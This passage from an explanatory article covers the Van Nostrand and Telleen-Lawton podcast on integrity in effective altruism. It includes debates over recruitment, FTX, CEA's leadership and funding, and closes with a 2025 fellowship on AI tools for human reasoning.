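Her other main objection was to recruiting students. She believed that a movement could do this responsibly, but that EA neither screened students nor told them enough about what they were joining, and was drawing them into a setting where being naive would hurt them. She also thought that the movement was doubling every two years by adding students, and that this made reform harder each year.

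This rested on a general view that movements drift over time towards the standards of the society around them, because those are the easiest to keep. A group that wants unusually good epistemics therefore has to fight for them constantly. Van Nostrand did not know whether EA was getting worse by 5 or 25 per cent a year, but said it was not correcting itself fast enough. She expected a few people to start a "lifeboat", a smaller movement with more integrity, before EA changed course.

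### Why Telleen-Lawton stayed

In *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?* (2024), the post that introduced the episode, Telleen-Lawton wrote that he would have left EA when she did if he had had her experience. He agreed that leaving was right for her. But he thought EA was ready for a renaissance, and he wanted to put more effort into repairing it.

When Van Nostrand pressed Telleen-Lawton on which EA leaders he most resonated with, he had a list of friends, most of whom did not want to be discussed in public. He saw their reluctance as a bad sign for the movement's health. She suggested that people who do not care about the leaders who can steer a movement are not really part of it. They agreed that those leaders did not want the power they had, and he included among them Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder he had known since 2011.

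They also agreed on a test taken from the Harry Potter stories. In it, a young wizard should check the integrity of Hogwarts before graduating, because one who trusts the school without checking could become a villain. Telleen-Lawton would likewise challenge EA to meet his standards of integrity, and he would leave if he gave up on it meeting them.

They therefore disagreed less than the format suggests. He did not defend the movement as it stood, and they differed mainly about its prospects. But the agreement as he published it set no deadline and no standard that an outsider could check, so it is hard to say what would count as the movement failing.

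### Integrity before power

One reader of the post described their own loyalty to the movement as "cause-first", meaning they would call themselves an effective altruist as long as the community put its resources into whatever did the most good. Van Nostrand seemed to them "member-first", because she cared about how members treated one another.

Telleen-Lawton liked the distinction but proposed another, between putting alignment or integrity first and putting power or impact first. By "alignment" he meant that of institutions, not AI systems. He wrote that alignment should be the highest priority for practically any institution this century, and that power should come first only to the extent that the institution believes it has solved alignment at that level of power.

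His example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Telleen-Lawton wrote that until the movement learned to put alignment before impact, "we aren't ready for as much power as we had at SBF's height". In his view, even honestly earned money on that scale would have been too much for a movement that had not learned how to stay honest while spending it.

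The rule's obvious weakness is that the institution judges its own readiness, so one that overrates its integrity will pass. The Hogwarts test helps a little, because it makes individual members responsible for checking and gives them a reason to leave, but it depends on their being willing to give up friends and often jobs.

The reader accepted that integrity versus impact was the more precise way to frame the question, but would not put either first in every case. They would rather the next $1 million went to EA's Animal Welfare Fund than to a new foundation for studying and improving the movement's epistemics. They also rated the community's integrity higher than Telleen-Lawton did. As they saw it, the evidence against the community was that some advocates had made false claims about vegan diets on Facebook and nobody had corrected them. They had never heard a vegan advocate make such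 a claim, though many more cases might change their mind.

The exchange ended without an answer from Telleen-Lawton. But comparing grants does not fully address his point. A foundation for epistemics could be a poor use of $1 million even if integrity should come first, because a movement may protect its integrity mostly through restraint, such as turning down a donor or growing more slowly.

Another reader did answer the point about Facebook, arguing that people have more responsibility for the standards of their own movement than for those of strangers, and a better chance of improving them. The reader added that it is unacceptable to mislead someone about a health risk to change what they eat. This reader thought effective altruists were especially prone to letting good ends excuse bad means, and saw FTX as painful proof.

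### How strong was the evidence?

Near the end of the recording, Telleen-Lawton predicted that listeners would object to the lack of specific evidence, and Van Nostrand replied that she had written hers down beforehand. Several listeners did raise that objection, and it became the main complaint.

The nutritional tests were small. The interim report covered six people and the second round about 20, although Van Nostrand had heard from others who got tested after reading her work and guessed that there were at least twice as many of them. A critic compared these figures with a movement of more than 7,000 people, nearly half of them vegan or vegetarian, and asked how many people in the second round were vegan. The critic did not dispute her claim that vegan diets involve trade-offs. The tests can support that claim and were enough to justify a warning, but they cannot show how common the problem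 was across EA.

They show even less about honesty, which was her real subject. In the summer of 2022, one listener had been a vegetarian newcomer in a Bay Area office used by effective altruists and rationalists, among the sort of people she was worried about. This listener had learned about the nutritional risks mostly from other effective altruists. The listener thought that the number of unusually truthful people in EA had probably not fallen, and that more conventional people had joined.

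Sarah Cheng wrote the longest reply, in a personal capacity. She had just become interim head of the EA Forum project at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups. She accepted that "heavy and dogmatic" described student recruitment fairly accurately while FTX money was available, but said that much had changed since. The movement had roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022, and its growth had slowed sharply after FTX collapsed. She thought Van Nostrand was exaggerating and working from old information, and noted that Telleen-Lawton had seldom challenged Van Nostrand.

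Cheng seems to have had the stronger argument on growth, since she could point to recent data and Van Nostrand offered none. Yet her account of the FTX years, when the movement used its new money to recruit faster than it could recruit well, also fits Telleen-Lawton's warning.

Van Nostrand had also argued that criticism on the EA Forum was often anonymous because people were afraid to sign it, while critics on LessWrong used their names or stable pseudonyms. Cheng suggested that EA has a few large funders, so people have more to lose, and that its members are more cautious to begin with. She offered to post things under her own name if others were too scared to.

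Van Nostrand proposed two bets instead of arguing further. She thought CEA had a habit of starting projects with good intentions, admitting years later that they had gone badly, and blaming leaders who had since left. The first bet was that within three years a CEA representative would repudiate a major project begun under its new head, Zach Robinson. The second was that in a few years' time new posts would criticise the recruitment of 2024. Cheng turned down both, saying she had little idea whether the first would happen and would not be very surprised by the second. Her candid answer weakened her reassurance that student recruitment had improved.

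They came closest to agreeing about leadership. Cheng said CEA was beginning to see itself as leading the movement, which it had not done before. She thought it mattered that somebody felt responsible for where EA was going, and that being responsible required using some power. Telleen-Lawton had wanted to hear about a world in which leaders took that responsibility and used that power.

Lincoln Quirk, a board member of the charity Effective Ventures, was less hopeful. Quirk agreed with much of the criticism, read nearly all of Van Nostrand's posts and occasionally cited them to other leaders, and so thought the posts had done more than she could see. But after more than a year in one of the movement's most influential positions, Quirk did not know how to use it to change EA and sensed that nobody else had a good way forward either. Van Nostrand was unmoved, as leaders had repeatedly asked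 her to assume that capable people who shared her values were working out of sight, and she would not do so without evidence.

### Bad systems or bad values

Listeners also argued about why recruitment had gone wrong. One, who worked at the funding site Manifund, blamed slow feedback, arguing that the people who plan student recruitment rarely see what becomes of the recruits, whereas a startup founder works next to new hires and soon learns which were mistakes. Asked why the EA and rationalist movements differ so much in size, reputation and achievements, this commenter gave systems about three times as much weight as individual values. They used "systems" to mean how organisations are set up and how money and information move between them.

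Their main opponent replied that kind and well-meaning people can still lack a commitment to candour, and will then give it up for growth or good publicity. The opponent rejected slow feedback as an excuse, because people rely on their values when they will not learn the results for years. The opponent also argued that values could explain a movement's current problems even if systems explained most of its overall success, just as a software company's current trouble may come from slow code reviews even if code reviews have little to do with why it succeeded.

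A third commenter raised the possibility that some recruiters do not care what happens to recruits, but conceded that it would take several long conversations to establish this about anyone. Nobody in the thread had held those conversations, so the argument rested on impressions. The distinction matters because EA could fix much of a problem with its systems by following up its recruits and telling organisers what it finds, but if the problem is the organisers' values, they would have no strong wish to act on that information.

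Van Nostrand considered AI safety the movement's most important subject but wondered whether it had "poisoned" EA, because the recruiting she disliked seemed aimed at AI safety and at building the movement itself. People in global development struck her as more grounded. Telleen-Lawton had worked in both fields, at GiveWell and at Anthropic.

### The later episodes

The hosts turned the conversation into a series, but they hoped for different things from it. On her Manifund funding page, *Elizabeth and Timothy Podcast on values in Effective Altruism*, Van Nostrand wrote that Telleen-Lawton wanted to help heal EA. She had given up on healing EA and hoped to find more like-minded people. She preferred many small donors to one large one because she saw the number of donors as a sign of whether anyone was listening. The page raised $7,810.

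They also took money from the movement they were criticising. Longterm Wiki's *Elizabeth and Timothy record a podcast about EA, integrity, and group intelligence* lists a grant of $9,750 in October 2024 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which it lists under CEA. The movement deserves some credit for paying for criticism of itself, although paying for criticism is easier than acting on it.

The second episode came out in January 2025. Van Nostrand's *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?* (2025) introduced it as a discussion of what Telleen-Lawton saw in EA and "the start of a road map for rescuing it". He later described it, in *Austin Chen on winning and SBF*, as the beginning of a plan for a renaissance that both hosts would endorse. Neither post lists the steps. Van Nostrand had given up on seeing EA repaired, but still helped to sketch a way to do it.

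Listeners to the first episode had already proposed their own fixes. One wanted the movement to elect a president with real authority who would answer to the members. Another objected that people would fight over who could vote, and that the winner might have no power over anyone with a large mailing list or a lot of money. A more modest proposal was to interview people who had become disillusioned, pick one common complaint, such as bad funding incentives, and found a small association designed to avoid it. The association could take on other problems if that worked.

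In the comments, Telleen-Lawton suggested publishing a complete recording of the podcast, with a transcript that listeners could correct, alongside a short version that linked back to it. He also thought the hosts should consider disclosing every use of automatic editing tools. In practice, guests and hosts could remove things they had said, on the theory that this was no worse than never having said them. The hosts aimed to mark serious cuts but did not guarantee it. This policy probably makes guests speak more freely, but listeners cannot always tell when a remark that explained an answer has been cut.

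In the third episode, in April 2025, the hosts returned to FTX with Austin Chen of Manifund, who had approved the podcast's funding page and given it $1,300. Chen argued that people had unwisely demonised Bankman-Fried and that he should be "freed and put back to work". According to Telleen-Lawton's post, Chen convinced neither host, though both valued having the debate in public. Telleen-Lawton's position fits what he had written the previous autumn, that someone's ability to produce large sums of money is not enough reason to give them power again.

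A later episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, dealt with a donor who was still giving, Good Ventures founder Dustin Moskovitz. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund with Good Ventures' money. He said a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

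Telleen-Lawton warned in the post that the episode was "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy had declined to provide a guest but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. One commenter, who admitted knowing little of the background, doubted Habryka's account of the motive and thought Moskovitz had moral objections to some of the work. If so, the donor was acting on principle. Either way, Telleen-Lawton's rule doesn't resolve the problem that a movement can keep its standards high and still depend on one person's judgement for most of its money.

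### AI for human reasoning

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) held a 12-week fellowship for people building AI tools, aiming to improve reasoning well beyond the effective altruism movement. It ran from 14 July to 3 October, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* (2025) justifies this work by arguing that AI may change the world so quickly that leaders become disoriented, misread the situation or fail to act together, any of which could end in catastrophe. The same technology might help them keep track of events, make decisions they endorse and coordinate. The foundation hoped this could ease races between rival developers and stop small, well-organised groups from exploiting everyone else. It thought the argument applied whether AI advanced gradually or suddenly.

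The programme was a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would explore possible uses, draw up plans and build prototypes with advice from experts in related fields. At the end they would present their work to possible funders, including the foundation, which was open to supporting some of them for longer or helping them start new organisations. According to FLF's job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, people anywhere in the world could apply, including those early in their careers.

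On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, described the kinds of tools it had in mind. They include systems that help many people check facts together, tools for planning for different scenarios, and standards for honest reasoning by AI. The conversation also covered the danger that people who rely on such tools will lose the skills the tools were meant to strengthen.

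Another danger is overconfidence, which participants in the 2022 Anthropic experiment showed on specialist questions. A tool for leaders in a crisis would need to guard against it, because leaders could seldom check their judgments against known answers afterwards.

The aim is close to CFAR's, but software could reach far more people than workshops do and record how they use it. Its makers should therefore find it easier to learn whether it helps.

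The foundation's announcement names neither fellows nor staff, so it does not show whether Telleen-Lawton took part in the fellowship as a fellow or helped to run it. No public source seems to document a post he has held in 2026.
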